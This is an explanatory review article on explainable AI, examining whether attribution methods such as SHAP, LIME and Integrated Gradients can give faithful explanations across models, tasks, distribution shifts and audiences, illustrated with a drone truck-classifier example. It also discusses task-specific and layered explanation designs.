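# General explainability: what it would take for AI explanations to hold across tasks in high-stakes systems

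## What an explanation of an AI system is, and what would make it general

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of helping people understand why an AI system produced an output or behaves as it does. In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN could already list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) dates the field's current revival to 2016, when researchers needed tools to understand deep neural networks, a new European data protection law had made explanation a legal question, and industry wanted explanations for safety-critical products. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its own XAI programme the same year.

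Researchers have mostly built and tested explanations for one task at a time. A typical method highlights the pixels that led an image classifier to its label, and its inventors test it on image classifiers. Explainability is task-specific when people design and validate explanations for one system doing one job for one kind of user. General explainability would require explanations that stay faithful and useful across models, tasks, operating conditions and audiences, without a redesign for each.

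### Why trained models are opaque

The developers of a neural network choose only its general form, a long chain of simple arithmetic, whereas the programmer of a conventional program chooses each of its rules. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. A network can have millions or billions of parameters, and it computes many more numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. An engineer can print out all of these numbers, but they help very little in understanding the network. Sheh and Monteath (2018) remark in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that one could "explain" any program by dumping the computer's memory at every instruction, but that nobody would understand the result for any but trivial problems.

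Suppose a drone photographs a vehicle parked beside a dirt road, and a classifier, a model that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, labels the vehicle a military truck. An analyst sees the label on a screen and reports it to a commander, who decides whether to attack. Software used this way is a decision-support system, meaning that it gives people analysis or recommendations while a person formally decides. The Australian Army Research Centre uses the term "vision AI" for closely related software that detects, tracks and labels items on a screen.

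It is possible that nobody in this chain knows what lies behind the label. *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, describes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate concealment, since armies classify the details of their targeting systems. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since few people could understand those details if they saw them. The third, which Sullivan considers the hardest, is a mismatch between how the model works and how people think. The classifier performs millions of arithmetic operations, which need not correspond to any steps a person would take, such as looking for wheels, then a cab, then a cargo bed. Even its own engineers, with full access and every relevant skill, cannot simply read off how it got from image to label. *How the machine thinks* makes the same division for civilian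 systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, so the division does not depend on the military setting.

A security clearance can remedy concealment and a training course can remedy lack of knowledge, but neither resolves the mismatch, which is the subject of most XAI research. Large language models have the same problem. Anthropic's interpretability team introduces its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of research papers, by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". However, Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that many autonomous weapons now in service contain little or no AI. For example, anyone who knows the rule followed by a missile that homes in on radar emissions can understand its behavior.

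### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is an account given to a person of why an AI system produced an output or behaves as it does. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish the explanation, which is information from the system, from the interpretation, which is the understanding a person gains from it. A person can misinterpret an explanation even when the information in it is accurate.

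The information can also be wrong. Suppose the analyst asks why the software labeled the vehicle a military truck, and it returns the photograph with the canvas-covered cargo bed highlighted in red. Most analysts would accept that, because they would have looked there themselves. But if the classifier had actually responded to the churned mud around the vehicle, the picture would be convincing and false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how well it matches what actually drove the model's output. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the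 accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

The mud has a real counterpart. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, worked with a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, an army truck among them. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, vehicle included, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Strictly, this shows that the ground gives the answer away, which is weaker than showing that a network with the whole image in view relies on the ground. An earlier experiment that Shaya cites comes closer. When Belloni and colleagues removed the background, the accuracy of an already trained classifier fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when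 they hid the vehicle. (An image with no background is also a strange input, which may account for part of the fall.)

A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as why a classifier called a vehicle a truck, while a global explanation accounts for the whole model, such as how it tells trucks from buses. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which reviews more than 50 surveys of the field, defines these standard terms this way. The commander needs a local explanation, and the officer who decides whether to buy the system needs a global one. People often want more after a mistake. Sheh and Monteath observe that if a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, its overseers will ask which features misled it and how its training produced the error, because the training may show where else the system will make it.

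Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation, such as the red highlighting on the cargo bed, comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. The alternative is a readable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation directly. A readable truck detector might add up points for length, number of axles and a covered bed, and that sum would also be the explanation. But a neural network would normally have to find the axles in the pixels, so only the last step would be readable. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer readable models where they are feasible, but note that many modern models, including language models, have no known readable form. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same tests of faithfulness applied to readable models as to post-hoc methods.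 They recall that many researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers by which some networks weigh parts of their input, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on this.

A post-hoc explanation need not be local, although Beaudouin and colleagues use the two terms as synonyms. For example, an engineer can fit a small decision tree to imitate the truck classifier on every image, and the tree is a post-hoc explanation of the whole model.

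### Four senses of "general"

An explanation can be global without being general. A global explanation of the truck classifier covers everything that classifier does but may be useless for any other. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists how much of a model's behaviour a method covers as a separate design choice from how closely the method depends on one model. People who call an explanation method general may mean that it has any of four properties, and a method can have one without the others.

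A method is general across models if it still works, without redesign, when the army replaces its classifier with another supplier's. Model-agnostic methods run on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. For example, one can cover parts of the photograph and watch how the label changes. But a method can run on a model without explaining it. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) examined saliency maps, which mark each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output. Software can draw these maps for any differentiable model, including practically all modern neural networks. Yet Chaszczewicz concluded that nobody at the time could give concrete guarantees of the maps' reliability, and that they did not qualify as reliable explainers across tasks.

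Generality across tasks has to cover changes in both the model's task and the user's. The model's task can change from labelling one truck to counting a convoy or summarizing the day's footage. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that one method might be faithful for judging the tone of film reviews and unfaithful for answering questions. The user's task can also change with the same model. A commander wants to know whether to trust a particular label, while an auditor wants to know whether the classifier calls every vehicle near a barracks military. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) notes that finding the most helpful method for one user task doesn't establish which method to choose for the next.

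A method can also work across many tasks but few models, the reverse of the saliency map. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, and these oracles also worked on tasks quite unlike those they were trained on. But each oracle was trained on the activations of one model, and applied only to that model and further-trained versions of it.

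The drone's images may change when it moves to another province or when it snows. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. On a newer set of radar images, Shaya trained a network that scored 96.8% on the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on new ones. A network given only the vehicles scored 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background was reducing accuracy there. An explanation that stayed faithful through such a change would be valuable when the classifier failed, because it could show the analyst that the label now rested on the wrong features.

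The explainer may also fail. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied explainers that break a language model's activations down into a dictionary of recurring patterns learned from familiar text. Unfamiliar text, such as text in another language, shifts the activations into patterns that the dictionary covers poorly. They proved that, under a technical condition, any such misalignment makes the explainer miss some of the activity it is meant to capture. Their repair realigns the dictionary without the usual gradual retraining, but it requires a sample of activations from the new conditions, so someone must first notice that conditions have changed.

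The remaining sense is generality across audiences. Tomsett and colleagues describe a case much like the truck, in which a learning system helps to find a target, and identify six roles: the system's creators, the analysts who operate it, the commander who gives the order, the target, the people whose data was used in training, and the tribunal members who may later examine the order. The creators want to improve the system, while the target wants to know how to avoid detection, which gives the army a reason to withhold some explanations from some audiences entirely. Even people on the same side may need different explanations. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist, but an engineer needs the whole decision process, which would overwhelm the driver. According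 to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), current methods favour the developers' point of view too heavily.

### Four demands, and four views of how to meet them

Breadth alone would not make a method worth using. Its explanations would have to meet four demands wherever it went.

To be general, explanations of an AI system must be faithful on new tasks as well as on those where the developers checked them. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) warns that evaluation results for explanations tend not to hold outside the setting in which the explanations were tested.

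Explanations must improve the user's decision. A faithful explanation can fail to do this because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note, it can be correct but too coarse to give any insight. An unfaithful explanation can also lead to better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and so make better choices, although none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. Even for labels on a soldier's screen, which are simpler than explanations, the Australian Army Research Centre reports little empirical evidence for the common assumption that they reduce error.

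Explanations must satisfy the duty that requires them. The law of war requires a commander to verify that a target is a military objective, and Sullivan argues that this is difficult for someone who does not know what information a recommendation is based on. A tribunal asks a different question, and a bank's regulator applies different law.

Explanations must also be available when the decision is made. If a specialist needs a day to explain the truck label, the explanation could still be useful to the tribunal, but it would come too late for the commander.

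Researchers have not given these demands equal attention. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. The model's labels matched the researchers' own on 88% of a small sample, and the count excluded conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In their separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations as a goal.

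Four views compete over how to pursue general explainability, or whether to pursue it at all:

- One attribution method, which scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output, can serve for any model.
- Explanations and readable models have to be the product of separate work on each task, a view that draws on findings like Chaszczewicz's.
- A general-purpose explainer, such as the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, can put any of a model's internal activity into plain language.
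- Testing and well-trained teams, in which people can predict what the machine will do, matter more to those who use it than explanations, as Wood argues for the military.

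## The case for one attribution method that works on any model

If one attribution method could score the parts of any model's input, an army that replaced its truck classifier could keep its explanation software, and its analysts would not have to learn to read a new kind of score. An auditor could compare two suppliers' classifiers and see which relied more on a canvas tarpaulin. Such comparisons are hard while each project picks or invents its own method, and there are many to choose from. Schwalbe and Finzel classified more than 50 methods merely as examples for their taxonomy.

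*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues for a method that can explain any model, partly because it would let people compare models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of held-out posts. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. The same software could also explain a rival classifier of quite different design, so the two could be compared on the words they relied on as well as on accuracy.

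The other half of the case is mathematical. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) could not think of an experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from side effects of altering the data, so they turned to axioms, properties that any acceptable method ought to have. If only one method satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms, a proof can settle the choice without anyone judging which picture looks best. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved a theorem of this kind for their method, SHAP, which is now the nearest thing to a standard. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), which criticizes SHAP, quotes a count of more than 34,000 citations by May 2025.

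### How the four main methods work

Suppose that only two features in the drone's photograph matter to the truck classifier, the wheel layout (A) and a tarpaulin over the cargo bed (B). The model's output for "military truck" is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.40 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.90 with both. Alone, A adds 0.30 and B adds 0.10, but together they add 0.80. The remaining 0.40 comes from the combination, and a method that gives each feature a single score has to assign this to A, B or both.

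Gradient saliency is the oldest and simplest of the four methods. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score changes as that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives all the derivatives, and the saliency map shows their sizes. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 image competition. Their network had never trained on locations, but its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, so the maps often fell on the object.

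To take a derivative, we need features that vary smoothly. Let *a* and *b* run from 0 (feature absent) to 1 (present), and let the output be 0.10 + 0.30*a* + 0.10*b* + 0.40*ab*, which matches all four values above. At the photograph, where both features are present, the derivative is 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. These slopes add up to 1.20, so they can't be shares of an output of 0.90.

A slope can also be zero for a feature that decided the outcome. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output climbs from 0 to 1 as the only input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although nothing else could have raised the output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by looking at the whole climb. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of all features, such as a black image. The software then moves in a straight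 line from the baseline to the real input, computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the way, averages them, and multiplies each feature's average by how far that feature moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the model, *x* the photograph and *x′* the baseline. If the baseline has neither feature, the slope for A rises evenly from 0.30 to 0.70 along the line and averages 0.50, while the slope for B rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and averages 0.30. The two scores add up to 0.80, exactly the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the baseline. This property is called completeness. But the method needs the model's gradients, so it cannot explain a decision tree or a supplier's model that returns only labels.

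LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs only inputs and outputs. For an image, the software

1. divides the picture into patches of similar pixels,
2. makes many copies with random patches greyed out,
3. runs the model on every copy,
4. gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and
5. fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches are present.

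The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the truck case there are only four possible copies. If the full photograph counts 1, each one-feature copy a half and the empty copy a quarter, the best fit gives A a weight of 0.57 and B 0.37. Counting the copies differently would change these weights. For the full photograph, the fitted sum predicts 0.86, while the model outputs 0.90. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a simple sum may not be faithful where the model is strongly curved, and that patches cannot explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". They suggest showing users an estimate of how well the sum fits.

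SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the output is the payoff. One adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, notes how much the output changes when each arrives, and averages. If A arrives first it adds 0.30, and if it arrives second it adds 0.70, so A gets 0.50. B adds 0.10 when it arrives first and 0.50 when second, so B gets 0.30. In general, for feature *i* out of a set *F* of features,

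$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those features arrive before *i*. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose explanation is a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores, plus a starting value, to add up to the model's output, which amounts to completeness. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to score zero. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its score is no lower in the second. An auditor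 comparing two suppliers would want consistency. Lundberg and Lee also showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations that sum one score per feature, and that LIME yields Shapley values with the correct weights. In the truck case, those weights force the fitted sum to match the model exactly at the full and empty photographs, and the scores change from 0.57 and 0.37 to 0.50 and 0.30.

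This is the strongest form of the argument, since it makes rival methods better or worse approximations of one quantity. But *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves uniqueness for Integrated Gradients, as Lundberg and Lee did for SHAP, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the input is 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, which limits the output, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other", and a uniqueness proof settles the choice only for people who already agree on the axioms.

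### The same photograph against two backgrounds

Every calculation above required knowing what the model does when a feature is absent. A classifier can't process a photograph with a hole in it, so the software has to put something in the feature's place. SHAP normally fills in values from a collection of background data and averages the model's outputs. The calculations so far used scenes with neither feature as the background.

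Suppose the army uses the classifier in a province where every vehicle has a tarpaulin, and the software draws its background from there. When the software "removes" the tarpaulin from the photograph, it fills the space with another tarpaulin. The output with no features from the photograph is then 0.20, the value for B alone, and it rises to 0.90 when A is added, whether before or after B. A therefore gets 0.70 and B gets 0.

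| Method | Compared with | A (wheel layout) | B (tarpaulin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | slight changes to the photograph | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| LIME, with the weights above | copies with features removed | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP | a scene with neither feature | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP | a vehicle with a tarpaulin | 0.70 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same photograph, model and output, and neither contains an error. One explains why the output is 0.80 higher than for an empty scene, and the other why it is 0.70 higher than for an ordinary vehicle in that province. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the general point that the background data are part of what SHAP estimates, so changing the background changes the correct answer, however precisely the software computes it.

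An analyst who moved between the provinces and saw the tarpaulin's score fall from 0.30 to 0 might wrongly conclude that the classifier had stopped using tarpaulins. A truck photographed without one would still score 0.40 instead of 0.90. The auditor could also wrongly conclude that two suppliers' models behave differently, because identical models would report different scores if each supplier used its own data as background. The software therefore works in different contexts without redesign, but its scores are comparable across them only if they are based on the same comparison.

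How much this matters in practice depends on how far the contexts differ. *RelShap* (2026) treats the effect of the choice of reference data as negligible when they match the model's training data, and cites earlier work in which skewed or deliberately manipulated reference data badly distorted SHAP's scores. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that simulate physical systems, compared an all-zero baseline with an average one on two problems and found little difference in measured faithfulness. It scored each baseline against its own reference, so the test could not show whether the two explanations agreed. Sundararajan and colleagues regard a black image as a natural baseline for photographs, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data, such as the entries on a loan application, rarely have a neutral value (an income of zero, for example, is not neutral).

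### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The tarpaulin's score of 0 is an example of a wider problem. People often use attributions to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any similar method can be no better than guessing at this.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score must be what it would get if its own function were the whole model. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, with some of the baseline data lying outside the range of interest. Finally, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks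 of moderate size are.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone choosing between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with a feature near this input or that it falls. The user applies some rule to the score, and that rule has a success rate under each hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives rates of 50% and 50%, and always giving the same answer gives 100% and 0%. The theorem states that, for every complete and linear method and every rule, the two success rates that the user can count on add up to at most 100%.

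The proof is easiest to follow with a model that depends on a single feature, such as the brightness of the ground. Linearity lets us consider that feature alone. Completeness then requires its score to equal the model's output for this photograph minus its average output over the baseline data. If we keep the model the same near the photograph but change its outputs elsewhere, where some of the baseline data lie, the average changes and so does the score. With a large enough change, we can produce any score. We can therefore build two models with the same score, one whose output rises with brightness near the photograph and one whose output falls, so nobody can tell from the score alone which model they have.

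The theorem applies to three uses of attributions. The simplest is checking whether small changes in a feature affect the output. Another is recourse, in which a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower something, such as income, to get a better result. A positive score for income would not establish that earning more helps. The last is the search for spurious features, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray or the churned mud around the truck. A score of zero for the mud would not establish that the classifier ignores it.

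A proof about possible models might matter little for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and tested whether attributions could reveal the right direction for recourse and identify the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. That is discouraging for the truck example, which is an image. However, the experiments treated single pixels as features, and analysts don't ask about single pixels.

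The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. It also does not apply to linear models, which all of these methods describe correctly. It does not rule out better results for someone who knows more about how a particular model behaves away from the input. The scores themselves are still correct under Shapley's rule, which gives A 0.50 of the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. But users cannot infer from that share what the model will output for a changed photograph, which is what most of them want to do.

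### How often methods disagree

The four methods gave the truck different scores, but all ranked A above B. On real models, methods can disagree more seriously. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

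Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including all four described above, on tabular data, text and images. On a table of criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on text. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on fewer than 10% of the positions in a list of the 11 most important words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, a variant of gradient saliency that averages over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. The size of the regions being scored may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

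People mostly lacked a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the answers were either a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that they did not know. They chose SHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it. A shared standard may be emerging from habit, but SHAP's popularity is not evidence that it is the right choice.

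### Replies and repairs

Defenders can answer that much of the disagreement is only apparent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace it to choices built into the methods that users seldom see, such as what replaces an absent feature, which baseline to use, and how far from the input to look. Methods built on different choices compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their results to match. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that every study states its choices. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise attributes some misreadings to the baseline and to how software draws the results. This reply is convincing up to a point, and the last two rows of the truck table support it. But if there are many legitimate quantities, somebody has to choose one for each purpose,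 and a single method was supposed to spare people that choice.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) earlier proposed training the model so that different attribution methods produce similar scores, with an adjustable degree of agreement. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can make the same mistake. Chaszczewicz reports a related objection by Neely and colleagues, that checking one method against another assumes one of them is already nearly ideal. Randomisation tests at least check a method against the model, by comparing the method's maps for trained and untrained networks.

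Other researchers have changed the baseline. Some average Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) instead defines the reference point by the model's predictions, so nobody has to pick a reference image. Both approaches make the result depend less on one arbitrary image, but they do not help the analyst in the tarpaulin province, where the data themselves have changed.

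The more promising reply is to choose a baseline that fits the question. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) drops the background average and explains the change from the input to one specific alternative, such as the same truck without its tarpaulin. It also reports interactions separately. In the truck example, it would show the 0.40 that comes from the combination, which the Shapley value splits into 0.20 for each feature. An analyst would then know that the label depends on the two features occurring together. The drawback of this method is that somebody must choose the alternative.

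Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) question the axioms themselves in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They prove that the usual axioms leave very little choice of method. For a smooth model, any method that satisfies them, and whose scores do not jump when the model changes slightly, gives each feature roughly its gradient times its distance from the baseline. The possible error in this approximation grows with the model's curvature and the number of features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead keep only linearity. They first decide how to score the simplest possible model, which outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then add such boxes together to approximate any continuous model. Different ways of scoring the box reproduce several existing methods, so one still has to choose a scoring rule, but only for this simpler model.

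Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the values it takes as input. In their example, a model has two on/off features and always outputs 1 when the first is on. When the first is off, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. For an input with both on, the first feature guarantees the output by itself, but SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives the second 0.25. Fixing the first feature raises the average output by 0.25 if it is fixed before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is fixed after, so the two effects cancel out. In the corrected version, a set of features is worth 1 if fixing those features guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, so the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 0.

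Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring the overlap between the top-ranked features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small table of iris flowers. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is fair for most of the datasets but not for the irises. The result shows that being important on average is different from being sufficient to guarantee the output, and a commander might reasonably prefer the second.

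Even with the correction, the scores still depend on context, because for complex models nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. Suppose the software labels a vehicle "truck" whenever the output is above 0.5. If the sample contains all four kinds of vehicle, only A and B together guarantee the label, and each gets 0.5. If the sample comes from the province where every vehicle has a tarpaulin, A alone guarantees the label, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.

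Attribution is also limited when features carry the same information. A vehicle's length and its number of axles tend to rise together, so training can produce two equally accurate classifiers, one relying mostly on length and the other on axles. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. For the army, this means that retraining a classifier could reverse the explanation without changing the classifier's accuracy. The proof checker Lean has verified the core of the proof. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that SHAP can fail a consistency condition for redundant features, and meets several other stability conditions only under restrictive assumptions, such as a smooth model. One way out is to score correlated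 features as a group, so that length and axles would share one score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for correlated features, but also a positive result for group scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues themselves propose the most direct remedy, which is to skip the scores and query the model. To learn whether the classifier needs the tarpaulin, one can edit it out of the photograph and run the model again. The output drops from 0.90 to 0.40. For harder questions, one makes many random changes and checks for a large enough effect. Given a limit on how sharply a model's output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that respond to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so testing a whole photograph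 is impractical without some shortcut.

Querying a model repeatedly keeps much of the appeal of a single method. It needs only inputs and outputs, works on any supplier's model, and comes with a guarantee that SHAP lacks. But someone first has to specify which features to change, how far to change them, and how large an effect counts, and a result for the watermark doesn't show whether the mud affects the output.

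## The case for building explanations and readable models task by task

Advocates of task-specific explainability hold that people should rely on an explanation only for the use it was designed and tested for. They think every dependable explanation starts with someone deciding what to investigate, such as whether watermarks affect a classifier's output. Some go further and want developers to build the model itself for the task, in a form that people can read.

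### The missing link between method and task

Chaszczewicz reviewed explanation methods for images, text and graphs, and found that research on each had followed the same pattern. Researchers introduced a method on simple examples, without any guarantee relevant to a practical task. Later experiments cast doubt on the method, and further evaluations contradicted one another, so practitioners couldn't tell which version to use or when. Chaszczewicz's explanation is that nobody has connected the methods with the tasks. Each method solves a mathematical problem, and people use it hoping that the solution will help with their own task. Surveys rarely help them choose, because most sort methods by technique (gradients, attention) rather than by purpose, such as debugging a model or making a decision.

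One remedy would be a guarantee about the task itself. Many methods already have other guarantees, but these are often of little help. For example, a proof that a method recovers the coefficients of a linear model doesn't help someone using a neural network, and the axioms behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients don't guarantee answers to the questions users usually ask. Chaszczewicz wants theory that starts from a specific task, holds under the conditions in which people will use the method, and makes its assumptions clear to them. Bilodeau and colleagues' watermark test comes close, but it assumes a limit on the model's behaviour that an army may be unable to check if it bought its classifier.

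The other remedy is to test the explanations on the real task, with the people who do it. Good examples are scarce. Chaszczewicz describes a well-known study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better when they saw a model's predictions along with explanations. The experiment didn't test predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the improvement. In another study, explanations made people less likely to follow an AI system's mistakes, but the task was finding the way out of a maze rather than high-stakes work.

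Even a realistic test may not settle whether explanations help. Two studies asked the same group of experts to spot fraudulent card payments. One found better results with explanations than without, and the other, with a slightly different set-up, found no significant difference. This is a problem for the task-by-task view. If a small change in the experiment can change the result, then "spotting card fraud" may already be too broad to count as one task, and it isn't obvious how narrow a task would have to be. Chaszczewicz can reply that a general method would be even harder to evaluate, because nobody could estimate its reliability on every task in the world, whereas a developer who builds a method for one application needs to evaluate it only there. Until there is evidence that an explanation works for the task at hand, the advice is to treat it as another black box that may be useful but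 shouldn't be trusted.

### One task, several audiences

Even after choosing a task, designers must decide who the explanation is for. Tomsett and colleagues work out what people in each of their six roles would need. In the targeting case, the analyst wants to know whether the system was asked the right question, because the commander will act on the answer. The commander needs reasons for that answer and would probably gain little from a description of the system's internals. People whose data was used to train the system never see an output, so only information about the system itself can help them. Examiners' needs differ because a safety tester looks at outputs the system might produce, while a tribunal looks at those it did produce.

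Explaining every task separately to six audiences would take a great deal of work. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) suggests putting everything into one "explanation object", from which each recipient takes what they need. The object has three layers, each linked to the one below. The paper's example is a wildlife camera whose software labels an image "gorilla". *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) applies the same layers to a military case. Street cameras in a market record what looks like an outbreak of violence. The system then retrieves recent sound recordings, which contain rhythmic chanting, and together the images and sound suggest a harmless local dance.

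| Layer | Mainly for | Wildlife camera | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Developers and theorists | A map of the pixels that mattered | The parts of the video and sound that mattered |
| Justification | Developers and users | Notes linking those pixels to features of a gorilla | What the movements and chanting mean |
| Assurance | Users and people concerned with ethics | Examples showing that the software does not label humans as gorillas | Evidence that the system considered both harmless and aggressive readings |

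The links are meant to keep the justification from being made up afterwards. This works only if the bottom layer is sound, and in the first example that layer is a saliency map. Preece and colleagues themselves warn that many attribution methods are unstable or unreliable. Neither paper tested the layered object on users.

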